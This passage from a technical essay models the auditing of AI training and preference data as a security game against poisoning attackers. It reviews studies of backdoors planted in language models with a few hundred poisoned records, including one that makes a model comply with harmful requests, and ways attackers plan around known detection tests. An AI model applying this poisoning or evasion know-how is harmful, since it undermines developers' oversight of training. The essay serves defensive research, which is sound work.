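The proposed remedy is for the auditor to commit to a rule that assigns an audit policy to each set of payoffs it might learn, rather than to a single policy. The auditor chooses the rule so that the attacker does not benefit from lying, and either announces it or lets the attacker discover it. In the three-batch example, the auditor could use (0.25, 0.74, 0), which leaves 0.01 of an audit unused, whenever the game looks zero-sum. An attacker with the pretended gains would then strictly prefer batch 2, so a liar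 must corrupt batch 2 to keep up the pretense. Its real gain there is only 1.56, less than the 3.75 it gets by behaving honestly, so this particular lie is unprofitable.

Other lies might still benefit the attacker, so the auditor needs a rule that handles all of them. Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm to find the best rule when the defender can list the attacker's possible payoffs, and a rule of thumb based on quantal response for cases where it cannot. Under the rule of thumb, the defender deliberately chooses somewhat randomly among good options instead of always playing the policy that looks best. In simulations on random games, both methods clearly improved the defender's payoff compared with ignoring manipulation.

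The remedy assumes that the attacker never drops the pretence, because the defender would notice. But an auditor who finds only a small share of the corruption may not notice for some time. This matters most when the attacker feigns carelessness rather than different payoffs. Suppose the strong attacker in the zero-sum example corrupts batches at random while the auditor uses the minimax policy and estimates λ. The pretence lowers the attacker's harm from 3.75 to 3.50 per round. If the auditor concludes that λ is 0 and starts auditing only batch 1, the attacker can switch to batch 2 and do harm of 6 per round. That is 2.25 more than the original 3.75, so one such round makes up for nine rounds of pretending.

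## An attacker who can corrupt only so many records

The attackers described so far differ in what they know, what they want and how well they choose, but each corrupts one whole batch per round. In practice, an attacker has to corrupt data record by record. An annotator can submit only so many judgements in a week, and an outsider who wants to submit more has to open or buy more accounts. An attacker's corruption budget is the number of records it can alter or insert. An attack that needs more records than that fails whatever the auditor does.

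### How many records an attack needs

Earlier work on poisoned training text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were never enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

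The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments used simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour may take more records. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives later safety training, and they call the existing evidence inconclusive, but Kim and colleagues write that such effects can persist.

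The number of preference records an attacker must corrupt depends on the training method. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the language model against a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor through DPO by corrupting 0.5% of a public dataset of 42,537 comparisons, or about 212 records. They contrast this with at least 4% for PPO, a figure from earlier work by others, which would be about 1,700 records in the same dataset.

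The 0.5% figure applies only to records that the attacker selected for their influence on the model, so the contrast is less clear than it looks. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model with 0.5% of its records corrupted scored 3.42 when the attacker selected the records this way and 2.26 when it picked them at random. Random corruption reached 3.43 only at 4%. To select influential records, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a version of the model trained on clean data. This selection also depends on the model, since the most influential records for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for two other models. An annotator who sees only their own assignments is closer to the random case and would need to corrupt about eight times as many records.

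An attacker who uses no trigger has to corrupt far more records. Without a trigger, corrupting a selected 25% of the records had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%. All these figures come from a dataset of one size, so they do not show whether the percentage or the number of corrupted records matters. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number matters.

### The chance of finding one

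Suppose m of N records are corrupt and the auditor checks n records at random. A single check misses the corruption with probability 1 − m/N. The chance that all n checks miss it is about (1 − m/N)ⁿ, so the auditor finds at least one corrupted record with probability

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

If the auditor never checks the same record twice, the true chance is slightly higher. For small m/N, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−nm/N), which reaches 95% when n is about 3N/m.

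| Corrupted records | All records | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any large number | 300 |
| 1,701 (4% of the preference data) | 42,537 | 74 |
| 212 (0.5% of the preference data) | 42,537 | 600 |
| 250 | 10 million | 120,000 |

If an attack takes 250 records however large the dataset is, the auditor has to check 3/250 of the data, or 1.2%, to have a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor's work therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, while the attacker's stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). If all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million, and the auditor would have to read 1.9 million. At two minutes each, that is about 31 years of full-time work for one person. At the same rate, the 600 checks for the preference dataset would take about 20 hours.

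The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every corrupted record they check. If the reviewer recognizes only a share s of them, the number of checks grows by a factor of about 1/s. With 1% of records corrupted, a reviewer who recognizes half of the corrupted records they check needs 600 checks instead of 300, and one who recognizes a tenth needs 3,000.

This correction works only if the reviewer's misses are independent. An attacker might corrupt only comparisons between two almost equally good answers, where a wrong mark looks like an honest difference of opinion. The reviewer may then miss every one. If there is a 50% chance that the whole attack is of a kind the reviewer cannot recognize, no number of checks can raise the chance of detection above 50%.

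Honest disagreement causes the opposite problem. Suppose a trusted reviewer disagrees with 20% of honest marks and with every corrupted one, and 1% of the marks are corrupt. In 300 checks, the reviewer will disagree with about 3 corrupted marks and 59 honest ones, and the auditor can't tell which are which. The auditor could look at the overall rate of disagreement, but the attack raises it only from 20% to 20.8%. Detecting this difference with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 27,000 checks, and the auditor must know the honest rate exactly. Software can't easily replace the reviewers. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried a standard method that looks for records with an unusual internal representation in the model, and it did not separate poisoned records from clean ones even when 5% were poisoned.

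Random checks at any practical rate can reveal an attack, but they find too few poisoned records to stop it. In the dataset of 10 million, 120,000 checks find three of the 250 poisoned records on average and leave 247. To get down to 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiments, the auditor would have to check about 60% of the data.

The alarm's usefulness depends on where the records came from. If all 250 came from one account, finding one leads the auditor to the rest, but if each came from a different account, finding one exposes no others. The auditor can limit how many records each account may submit. A limit of 50 forces an attacker who needs 250 to run at least five accounts, which costs the attacker more but also means that finding one record exposes at most 49 others.

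### Several batches at once

An attacker with several accounts can corrupt several batches in the same round. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr extended the security game to this case in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*. The attacker chooses L targets instead of one, and each side's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those targets.

In the three-batch example (harms of 10, 6 and 3), an attacker who corrupts two batches causes an expected harm of 7.5 under the one-attack policy (0.625, 0.375, 0). The auditor can reduce this by checking batch 1 with probability 0.7, which lowers the expected harm there to 3, the same as on batch 3. Checking batch 1 more often than that would only make the attacker choose batch 3 instead, so the remaining 0.3 goes to batch 2, where the expected harm is then 4.2. The best policy is therefore (0.7, 0.3, 0), with a total expected harm of 7.2.

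With more batches, the auditor can find the minimax policy by linear programming. If hᵢ is the harm of batch i, it minimizes

L × t + u₁ + … + uₙ,

where each uᵢ must be at least 0 and at least hᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − t. For any fixed policy, the smallest value of this expression is the sum of the L largest expected harms, which is what the attacker would choose. In the example, t is 3, u₂ is 1.2 and the other u's are 0, which gives 7.2 again.

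The auditor may not know how many batches the attacker can corrupt. The table shows the expected harm under four policies against a strong attacker.

| Audit policy | One batch corrupted | Two batches | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for one (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Best for two (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 4.2 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Best for three (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Compromise (0.775, 0.225, 0) | 4.65 | 7.65 | 9.9 |

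The compromise policy is never more than 0.9 worse than the best policy for the true number of attacks, and no other policy has a smaller maximum loss. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) includes a similar patrolling problem in which the defender does not know in advance how many attacks the attacker can make.

If the auditor plans for too many attacks, the harm still cannot exceed the planned amount, because every corruption adds harm. An attacker who corrupts only one batch does 4.2 in harm, which is below the planned 7.2 but above the 3.75 it would do if the auditor had planned for one corruption.

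Often the number of attacks doesn't affect the auditor's policy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the attacker in the one-attack equilibrium hits no target with a probability above 1/L, the auditor's policy is still an equilibrium policy with L attacks. In the three-batch example, the equilibrium attacker corrupts batch 1 with probability 0.375 and batch 2 with probability 0.625, so the condition fails for two attacks because 0.625 is above 1/2. With 100 equally harmful batches, the attacker corrupts each with probability 0.01, and the same audit policy remains optimal for any number of attacks up to 100. The number of attacks therefore matters less to the policy of an auditor with many similar batches than the three-batch example suggests.

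Outside zero-sum games, the number of attacks can reverse the defender's best policy. In another example from the same paper, a defender with one guard protects two targets. The attacker gains 2 from target 1 even if it is guarded, and at most 1 from target 2, so a single attack always falls on target 1 and the defender should guard it. With two attacks, the attacker hits both targets. Guarding target 1 then reduces the defender's loss by 1, while guarding target 2 reduces it by 2, so the defender should guard target 2.

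Such games are also harder to solve. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give a fast algorithm for the equilibrium when the attacker cannot see the policy, but prove that computing the Stackelberg policy is NP-hard. This hardness result does not affect an auditor who plans using only its own harms, because it can compute its minimax policy with the linear program above.

### When a few corrupted records do nothing

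The calculations above add up the harm from separate batches, but the poisoning experiments suggest that harm is not additive. A hundred poisoned documents had no effect, and 250 produced a working backdoor. The threshold lies somewhere between those numbers. An extra poisoned document does little well below the threshold but can matter a great deal near it.

Suppose a backdoor needs poisoned records from two of the three batches. If both escape the audit, the harm is 10, and otherwise it is zero. The attacker corrupts two batches and the auditor checks one, so the attack succeeds only if the auditor checks the third. Under the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0), the attacker corrupts batches 2 and 3, and the auditor checks batch 1 with probability 0.7, so the expected harm is 7. The one-attack policy (0.625, 0.375, 0) lowers it slightly, to 6.25. The best policy is to check each batch with probability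 1/3, which lowers it to 3.33. Uniform auditing was the worst policy in the original example, but it is the best one here because batch 3 is as useful to the attacker as any other batch for reaching the threshold.

With a threshold, the auditor also can no longer describe its policy by one probability per batch. Suppose the auditor checks two of four batches per round. It could toss a coin between checking batches 1 and 2 and checking batches 3 and 4, or it could choose at random among all six pairs. Both methods check each batch with probability 1/2. But if the attacker corrupts batches 1 and 2, both go unchecked with probability 1/2 under the coin toss and 1/6 under the random choice of pairs. The compact form of the game by Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues represents these two policies identically. ORIGAMI, the linear program above and the theorem about equilibria with L attacks all rely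 on that form and can give wrong answers here.

The minimax argument still holds. The auditor can choose the lottery over complete schedules that minimizes the largest expected harm, and no attacker within the planned budget can cause more expected harm than that, whatever it believes. But the auditor can no longer avoid the enormous number of schedules by working with one probability per batch.

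Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give an example of how large the error can be. An attacker removes nodes from a network of 20. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone causes a harm of 39, but removing both causes 238, because the two nodes hold the network together. Removing node 3 or node 4 alone causes 75, and removing both causes 142. A defender who adds up the separate harms expects 78 from the first pair and 150 from the second, and so guards the first pair with probability 0.34 instead of the correct 0.63. By their figures, this mistake raises the expected harm from about 89 to 157.

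They also prove that solving such a zero-sum game is as hard as finding the set of targets that maximizes a given function among all the sets the defender could guard. Some cases are easy, including attacks on tree-shaped or sparse networks, and others are NP-hard. To use the result, an auditor of training data would first need to know the harm from every combination of batches the attacker might corrupt. According to *Additive Security Games* (2022), games without additive harm have received much less study than games with it.

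### Proofs that a few corrupted records cannot matter

Souly and colleagues found their threshold by experiment, and a different attack might need fewer records. A certified defence proves a lower limit by changing how the developer trains the model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. It has four steps:

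1. Split the training data into k parts. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part from the record's own content, so an attacker cannot move one record by changing another.
2. Train k separate classifiers, one on each part.
3. To classify a new input, let all k classifiers vote and return the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate the certified radius from the gap between the top class and the runner-up. The radius is half the gap, rounded down, after counting one extra vote for the runner-up if it would win a tie.

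Inserting or deleting a record changes one part and so affects at most one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 35 of 50 classifiers vote for one class and 15 for another, and the first class wins ties, the radius is 10, because ten switches produce a 25 to 25 tie, which the first class wins.

Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old record and inserts a new one that may land in a different part. The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses its records. It applies to each input separately, so the attacker may use all its allowed changes to target a single input. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

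Levine and Feizi tested the method on standard image datasets. The number of tolerated changes in the table is the largest at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Attack | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
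| 50,000 small photographs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| 50,000 small photographs | Changed labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

The radius can never exceed k/2, so a large radius requires many parts. But more parts mean less data for each classifier. With 250 parts, a single classifier of photographs was right only 35% of the time, and the votes were so divided that the certified number fell from 9 to 5.

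If the attacker can change only labels, the results are much better. The images are then trustworthy, so every classifier can learn general features from all of them and needs only the labels from its own part of the data. Preference data would fit this case if the developer supplied the prompts and answers and the annotators only marked the better answer. It would not fit if the attacker could also write a trigger into the prompt.

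Training does not take much computation, because each classifier sees only a small share of the data. The 50 photograph classifiers took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. Using the system takes more computation, since each new input has to pass through all k models.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later refined the method by using each record in several classifiers in a structured way, which gives larger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, then no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples among N. If this is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each part uses the most data-efficient learner available.

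The theorem does not apply directly to a language model that writes free text, because there is no short list of classes to vote on. It does apply to a reward model that only picks the better of two answers, which is a choice between two classes. The developer would train k reward models on separate parts of the comparisons and let them vote. But to cover the backdoor attack of Pathmanathan and colleagues, the radius must be at least 424 and k at least 848, because each of the 212 altered records counts as two changes. Each reward model would then learn from only about 50 comparisons, and all 848 would have to agree. The certificate would also cover only the choice between two given answers, not the behaviour of a language model trained on many such choices.

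### Adding audits to a certificate

A certificate limits the damage from records that an audit misses, so the two methods can work together. The following calculations illustrate this by combining Levine and Feizi's theorem with elementary probability.

Suppose that an attacker inserts 15 records and the certified radius is 10. The certificate alone promises nothing, because 15 is more than 10. Now suppose the auditor removes each corrupted record independently with probability 0.5 before training. The attack can succeed only if at least 11 of the 15 records survive. The probability of that is

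(1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 1,941 / 32,768 = 5.9%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 11, 12, 13, 14 or 15 records can survive.

This figure is the maximum chance that the vote both is wrong, meaning different from what it would be without the inserted records, and has a radius of at least 10. The auditor calculates the radius from votes that the attacker may already have influenced, so a particular vote with a radius of 10 is not necessarily right with a probability of 94.1%.

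The benefit depends strongly on the share of corrupted records that the audit removes. The table gives the probability that more than 10 survive.

| Share removed | 11 records inserted | 15 inserted | 20 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 31% | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 90% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

An auditor who can check only 1% of the data gains almost nothing by just removing the corrupted records it finds. It gains more if it halts training and rechecks everything whenever it finds one. An attack with 15 corrupted records then succeeds only if the audit misses all of them. Compared with removal alone, this rule lowers the attack's chance of success from 98.7% to 21% at a removal rate of 10%, and from 5.9% to 0.003% at 50%. At 1%, the chance is still 86%. False alarms would make the rule expensive,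 since honest disagreement could halt training every week.

The calculation also assumes that the audit treats each record independently, but in the audit game the auditor checks whole batches. If the attacker puts all 15 records into batch 3, which the minimax policy (0.625, 0.375, 0) never checks, they all survive. If the auditor instead picks one of the three batches uniformly at random, all 15 still survive two times out of three. Spreading the records evenly would be worse for the attacker, because the check would remove five and leave ten, which is within the radius.

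If the batches are the same size, the auditor can do better with the same amount of work by checking a random third of the records in every batch. The attacker then gains nothing by concentrating its records. The chance that more than 10 of the 15 survive falls from 67% to 40%, and the chance of finding at least one rises from 33% to 99.8%.

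## An attacker who does not know which check is used

An attacker may not know how often the auditor checks each batch, or may not know what a check looks for. Knowing what a check looks for can help the attacker more than knowing the frequencies. In the zero-sum example, the cap of 3.75 on expected harm holds whatever the attacker believes about the frequencies, but it assumes that a check always finds the corruption. If the attacker can pick a kind of corruption that the auditor's test finds only one time in five, the minimax policy (0.625, 0.375, 0) leaves an expected harm of 8.75 on batch 1, and even checking batch 1 in every round would leave 8.

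### Two tests for wrong labels

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied attackers who know which check is used and attackers who don't. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker changes 1,500 of the labels (3%) but none of the images. In one version of the attack, a network trained on this data still classifies 89.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.6% after training on correct labels. But when the attacker adds a faint wave pattern to photographs of trucks, the network classifies 99.7% of them as deer.

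The auditor sees the images and labels but has no trusted labels, and it doesn't know which classes are involved or whether anyone has attacked. It acts once, before training, by deleting the records it finds suspicious. Unlike the auditor in the security game, it can test every record, because software does the testing. Its limit is the amount of good data it is willing to delete.

Both of the main tests use a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. The neighbourhood test finds the 20 images most similar to a given one, and the auditor deletes the image if more than half of them have a different label. The prototype test averages the features of all images with the same label and checks whether an image fits another class's average better than its own class's. In the version that Dey and Islam recommend, the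 auditor recalculates each average without the 20% of the class furthest from it, since wrongly labelled images tend to be among them.

Researchers often score such tests by AUROC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Dey and Islam kept the neighbourhood test fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features, in an attack that makes dogs pass for cats:

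| Network that supplies the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The first network has learned to fit the wrong labels, so a dog labelled "cat" ends up among the cats and looks normal there. The third network is only a control, because an auditor with correct labels would not need an audit. Its high score shows that the first network fails because of its training labels, not its design. The same problem may explain the earlier failure with preference data, where searching a poisoned language model's internal representations did not separate poisoned records from clean ones.

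Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious records, trained a new network from scratch on the rest, and measured how often the trigger still worked, because the backdoor can survive even when the AUROC is high. They compared the prototype test with SPECTRE, a defence that the attack's inventors recommend and that looks for unusual groups in the poisoned network's features. The figures are averages over three training runs.

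| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype test | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype test | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

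Even a network trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, so 24.3% is less harmful than it looks, though still far from harmless. The comparison also puts SPECTRE at something of a disadvantage, because it has to search every class. If the auditor could give SPECTRE the attacker's target class, it would find wrong dog and cat labels about as efficiently as the prototype test.

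The ranking by AUROC can be misleading. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype test (0.959 against 0.951). After the same number of deletions, however, attack success was 67.3% with Confident Learning, more than twice as high as with the prototype test. AUROC measures how well a test orders all 50,000 records, while the auditor deletes only the few thousand at the top of the list.

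### When the attacker knows the test

In all these comparisons, the attacker did not account for the audit. Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the auditor's test, feature network and scoring code, and let it plan around them. The prototype test, which had protected the network best, was the first to fail. On the dog-to-cat attack, it found only 1.4% of the wrong labels the attacker had placed to evade it. The cruder neighbourhood test found 58.5% of the same labels and was much harder to plan around.

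An obvious response is for the auditor to prepare publicly for one test and use another. Dey and Islam tried this with three training runs for each combination, deleting 5% of the data in each run. The table shows the attack success that remained after deletion. For comparison, it also shows the results for the unaware attacker at nearly the same number of deletions.

| Test the auditor used | Unaware attacker | Attacker planned around neighbourhood test | Attacker planned around prototype test |
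|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 53.6% | 13.8% | 22.2% |
| Prototype | 24.3% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

Switching tests did not restore protection. It made protection slightly worse against the attacker who had planned around the neighbourhood test, and made no detectable difference across three runs against the other attacker. Against this other attacker, the neighbourhood test caught 45% of the wrong labels and the prototype test caught 28%, but the resulting networks were almost equally vulnerable.

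The table also shows that the aware attacker hid its labels better but did no more damage than the unaware one. Deletion lowered the aware attacker's success by only 4 to 5 percentage points, so its success must have been below 30% before deletion, compared with 94.7% for the unaware attacker. It gave up most of the backdoor's strength to stay hidden. An attacker who knew the auditor would use the neighbourhood test and wanted the strongest backdoor would have done better to ignore the test and accept the deletions.

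If these three attacks were the only ones possible, the auditor should always use the prototype test and could announce it, because no attack would then succeed more than 24.3% of the time. Choosing between the tests by coin toss would raise that maximum to about 39%. But these figures cover only the damage that remains after deletion. An auditor who uses the test as an alarm, rechecking everything when it goes off, loses far more when the attacker knows how to avoid it.

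For some pairs of classes, an aware attacker has almost no way to avoid detection. When Dey and Islam required every changed label to pass the neighbourhood test, the truck-to-deer attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. Trucks look so unlike deer that any truck labelled as a deer stands out. By their count, this kind of mislabelling stands out for 29 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes. The count requires correct labels, so an auditor can't make it for a dataset it suspects. Dey and Islam also trained networks for only one of the 29 pairs.

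The evidence comes from one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and four pairs of classes. DINOv2 was probably trained on many similar pictures, and the tests might do much worse on medical scans. Most importantly, the aware attacker could adapt only part of its attack to the test. A less restricted attacker might hide just as well and keep more of the backdoor's strength, so the 24.3% figure is not a guarantee.

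### Drawing the test by lot

Randomizing over tests can give a guarantee when each test misses something that another finds. Suppose an auditor can run only one of two tests, A and B, on each batch, and the attacker has three options (the numbers are invented). It can design the corruption to evade A, which lowers A's chance of finding it to 20% but leaves B's at 90%. It can do the reverse. In both cases, the corruption does harm of 10 if the test misses it. Or it can design the corruption to evade both tests, which lowers each test's chance to 20% but also reduces the harm to 5, much as hiding weakened the backdoor in the experiment.

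| Auditor | Attacker plans around A | Around B | Around both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Always uses B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Tosses a coin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The coin toss limits expected harm to 4.5, even if the attacker knows both tests and the odds, as long as it doesn't know the result. If the attacker could plan around both tests without reducing the harm from 10, the expected harm would be 8 whatever the auditor did. How much randomizing helps therefore depends on whether one attack can beat all the tests at full strength.

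*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) studies this kind of random choice among filters. The defender finds the centre of the data and removes every point more than a chosen distance away. The attacker adds false points, which do more damage the further out they lie. A strict filter stops the most damaging points but also removes more genuine data. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the damage from the false points that survive plus the damage from losing genuine data.

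This game generally has no equilibrium in fixed choices. If the defender fixes the filter, the attacker places its points just inside it. The defender then does better by tightening the filter slightly, and the attacker moves its points inward again. At some distance, tightening further would harm the defender more by removing genuine data than it would help by removing poison, so the defender does best to open the filter wide, and the attacker moves back out. Ou and Samavi describe this as a proof that no pure equilibrium exists, but in their proposition they claim only that one is "very unlikely". The exception is a dataset where poison stops doing harm at the same distance at which tightening stops benefiting the defender.

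A mixed equilibrium does exist, and in it the attacker must be indifferent between the filters' edges. For every filter the defender might draw, the damage from a point at its edge, multiplied by the probability that the point survives, has to be the same. Ou and Samavi approximate the mixture in four steps:

1. Choose a small number of filters.
2. Calculate the probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between them.
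3. Add the damage from the attacker's best response to the average cost of lost genuine data.
4. Adjust the filters to lower this total, and repeat until it stops falling.

Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, with a simple spam classifier and an attacker who controls 20% of the training data. With two filters, the method removed 5.8% of the data with probability 0.512 and 15.7% otherwise. A false point at the edge of the looser filter survives only when the defender draws that filter. For the attacker to be indifferent between the two edges, that point must do 1/0.512, or about 1.95, times as much damage when it survives as one at the edge of the stricter filter. The classifier was right 85.6% of the time with two filters and 86.1% with three, and adding more made little difference. Ou and Samavi report that both mixtures did better than every fixed filter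 they tried against an attacker who knew the filter.

The experiment is small, and the 0.5-point difference between two and three filters amounts to about seven of the 1,381 test emails. The two-filter and three-filter solutions are also hard to reconcile. With three filters, each had a probability of about 1/3, which implies that a point at the edge of the loosest filter does three times as much damage as one at the edge of the strictest. The loosest filter was the same in both solutions and the strictest barely changed, from 15.7% with two filters to 16.3% with three, so at least one of the mixtures must be a rough approximation. The method also estimates damage from experiments with fixed filters, and an error in that estimate weakens the guarantee just as an error in the harm of a batch does.

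Randomness alone does not provide a guarantee. *StratDef* (2022), a defence for malware detectors, picks a detector at random, either with equal probabilities or favouring higher-ranked detectors. Neither rule chooses probabilities to minimize the worst-case harm. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) adds random noise to training images and argues that an attacker cannot prepare for it, since even simple on-off noise has 2ᵖ patterns for an image with p pixels. But one attack that works against most patterns may be enough. The same paper notes that earlier attacks withstood random cropping and flipping once their designers expected it.

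Whether players need to randomize also depends on the defender's options. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, the defender decides only whether to defend. If the attacker gains from attacking even against the defence, and the defence costs less than the damage it prevents, then it is an equilibrium for the attacker always to attack and the defender always to defend.

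### Trimming data that arrives every week

A developer who buys data continually can also change the filter in response to what arrived before. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a collector who trims the most extreme values in every round. The attackers can work together and know the previous round's threshold. The paper explicitly excludes attackers who can't find out the threshold, so its model describes how informed attackers adapt but doesn't measure how much it would help to keep the threshold secret.

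In a single round, the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma: the attacker poisons heavily and the collector trims heavily, although both would be better off if both were milder. If the rounds go on indefinitely, the collector can tacitly offer to trim lightly as long as the attacker poisons mildly, and to trim heavily from then on if the data gets noticeably worse. Fu and colleagues call this tit-for-tat, though the punishment is permanent. Random variation in honest data will eventually trigger the punishment, so they add an "elastic" rule that tightens the threshold in proportion to the last round's poisoning and relaxes it afterwards.

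Their theorem states when an attacker keeps to the tit-for-tat bargain. Let g be its gain per round if it cheats, δ the part of g it gives up by complying, d the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one, and p the probability that cheating goes unnoticed. Complying forever is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d). Cheating until the collector notices is worth g/(1 − dp). The attacker complies if

δ < g × d(1 − p)/(1 − dp).

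With d = 0.9, an attacker will give up as much as 82% of its gain to keep the bargain if the collector notices half of all breaches, but at most 8% if the collector notices only one in a hundred.

Other results in the paper have a weaker basis. Fu and colleagues assume as an axiom that the two sides' payoffs develop like a mechanical system that follows the principle of least action, and they derive from this that payoffs under the elastic rule oscillate like masses on a spring. The axiom does not follow from the players' incentives, so these results do not limit the harm the way a minimax policy does.

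In one experiment, 40% of the data was poisoned and the original dataset had 600 records. A classifier was right 96.8% of the time without poison and 95.5% with poison and no trimming. With a fixed threshold that the attacker knew exactly, accuracy was 94.9%, lower than with no trimming. Tit-for-tat reached 96.1%, and the two elastic versions reached 95.6% and 95.7%. In separate clustering tests, no trimming worked best when poison was rare, because trimming then removed mostly honest data.

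Fu and colleagues also conclude that an attacker gains more by following its equilibrium strategy than by departing from it. Under the elastic rule, poison made up 14% of the remaining data when the attacker followed the strategy and 23% when it was at its greediest. These shares do not measure how much damage each poisoned value does, so they neither confirm nor refute the conclusion.

The bargain would suit few auditors of preference data. It tolerates mild poisoning because damage in the model grows with the size and number of false values. But a backdoor can work with a few hundred ordinary-looking records, which an attacker could supply while keeping to the bargain.

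### Secrecy against public design

Cryptographers generally assume that the enemy knows how a system works and lacks only the key. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if its design fell into enemy hands. In an audit, the random draw serves as the key. The auditor can make a new draw every round without extra work, whereas a leaked test cannot be made secret again, and finding a new one takes research.

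Secrecy can help because a real attacker often guesses wrong. If the auditor in the example with two tests always uses A in secret, an attacker who plans around B does harm of only 1. But an attacker who guesses between A and B at random does 4.5 on average, the same as under the coin toss, and one who hears about A from a former employee does 8. Secrecy is therefore better than the coin toss only if the attacker guesses worse than chance. An attacker who doesn't know which tests exist may well do so, but the auditor can't prove it. An attacker can also succeed without knowing which defence it faces, as in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), where the attacker gets past several defences by being inconspicuous in general.

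A public design can come with a proof, but only for the attacks it considers. The coin toss limits harm to 4.5 if the attacker has only the three options and the detection rates are right. Certified defences go further and cover every choice of records within the corruption budget. An auditor can also combine a proof with secrecy by choosing a lottery whose guarantee would hold even if the lottery were public, and then not publishing it.

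The game that Kim and colleagues propose includes only one kind of check, but adding others takes little new theory. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the auditor applies test j to batch i, with at most one test per batch, and let sⱼₖ be the probability that test j finds corruption of kind k. If hᵢₖ is the harm of that corruption in batch i, the expected harm from choosing it is

hᵢₖ × (1 − pᵢ₁s₁ₖ − pᵢ₂s₂ₖ − …).

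This value is linear in the audit probabilities, so a linear program can find the policy that minimizes its maximum for an attacker who corrupts one batch. Measuring the detection rates against attackers who know the tests is the hard part.

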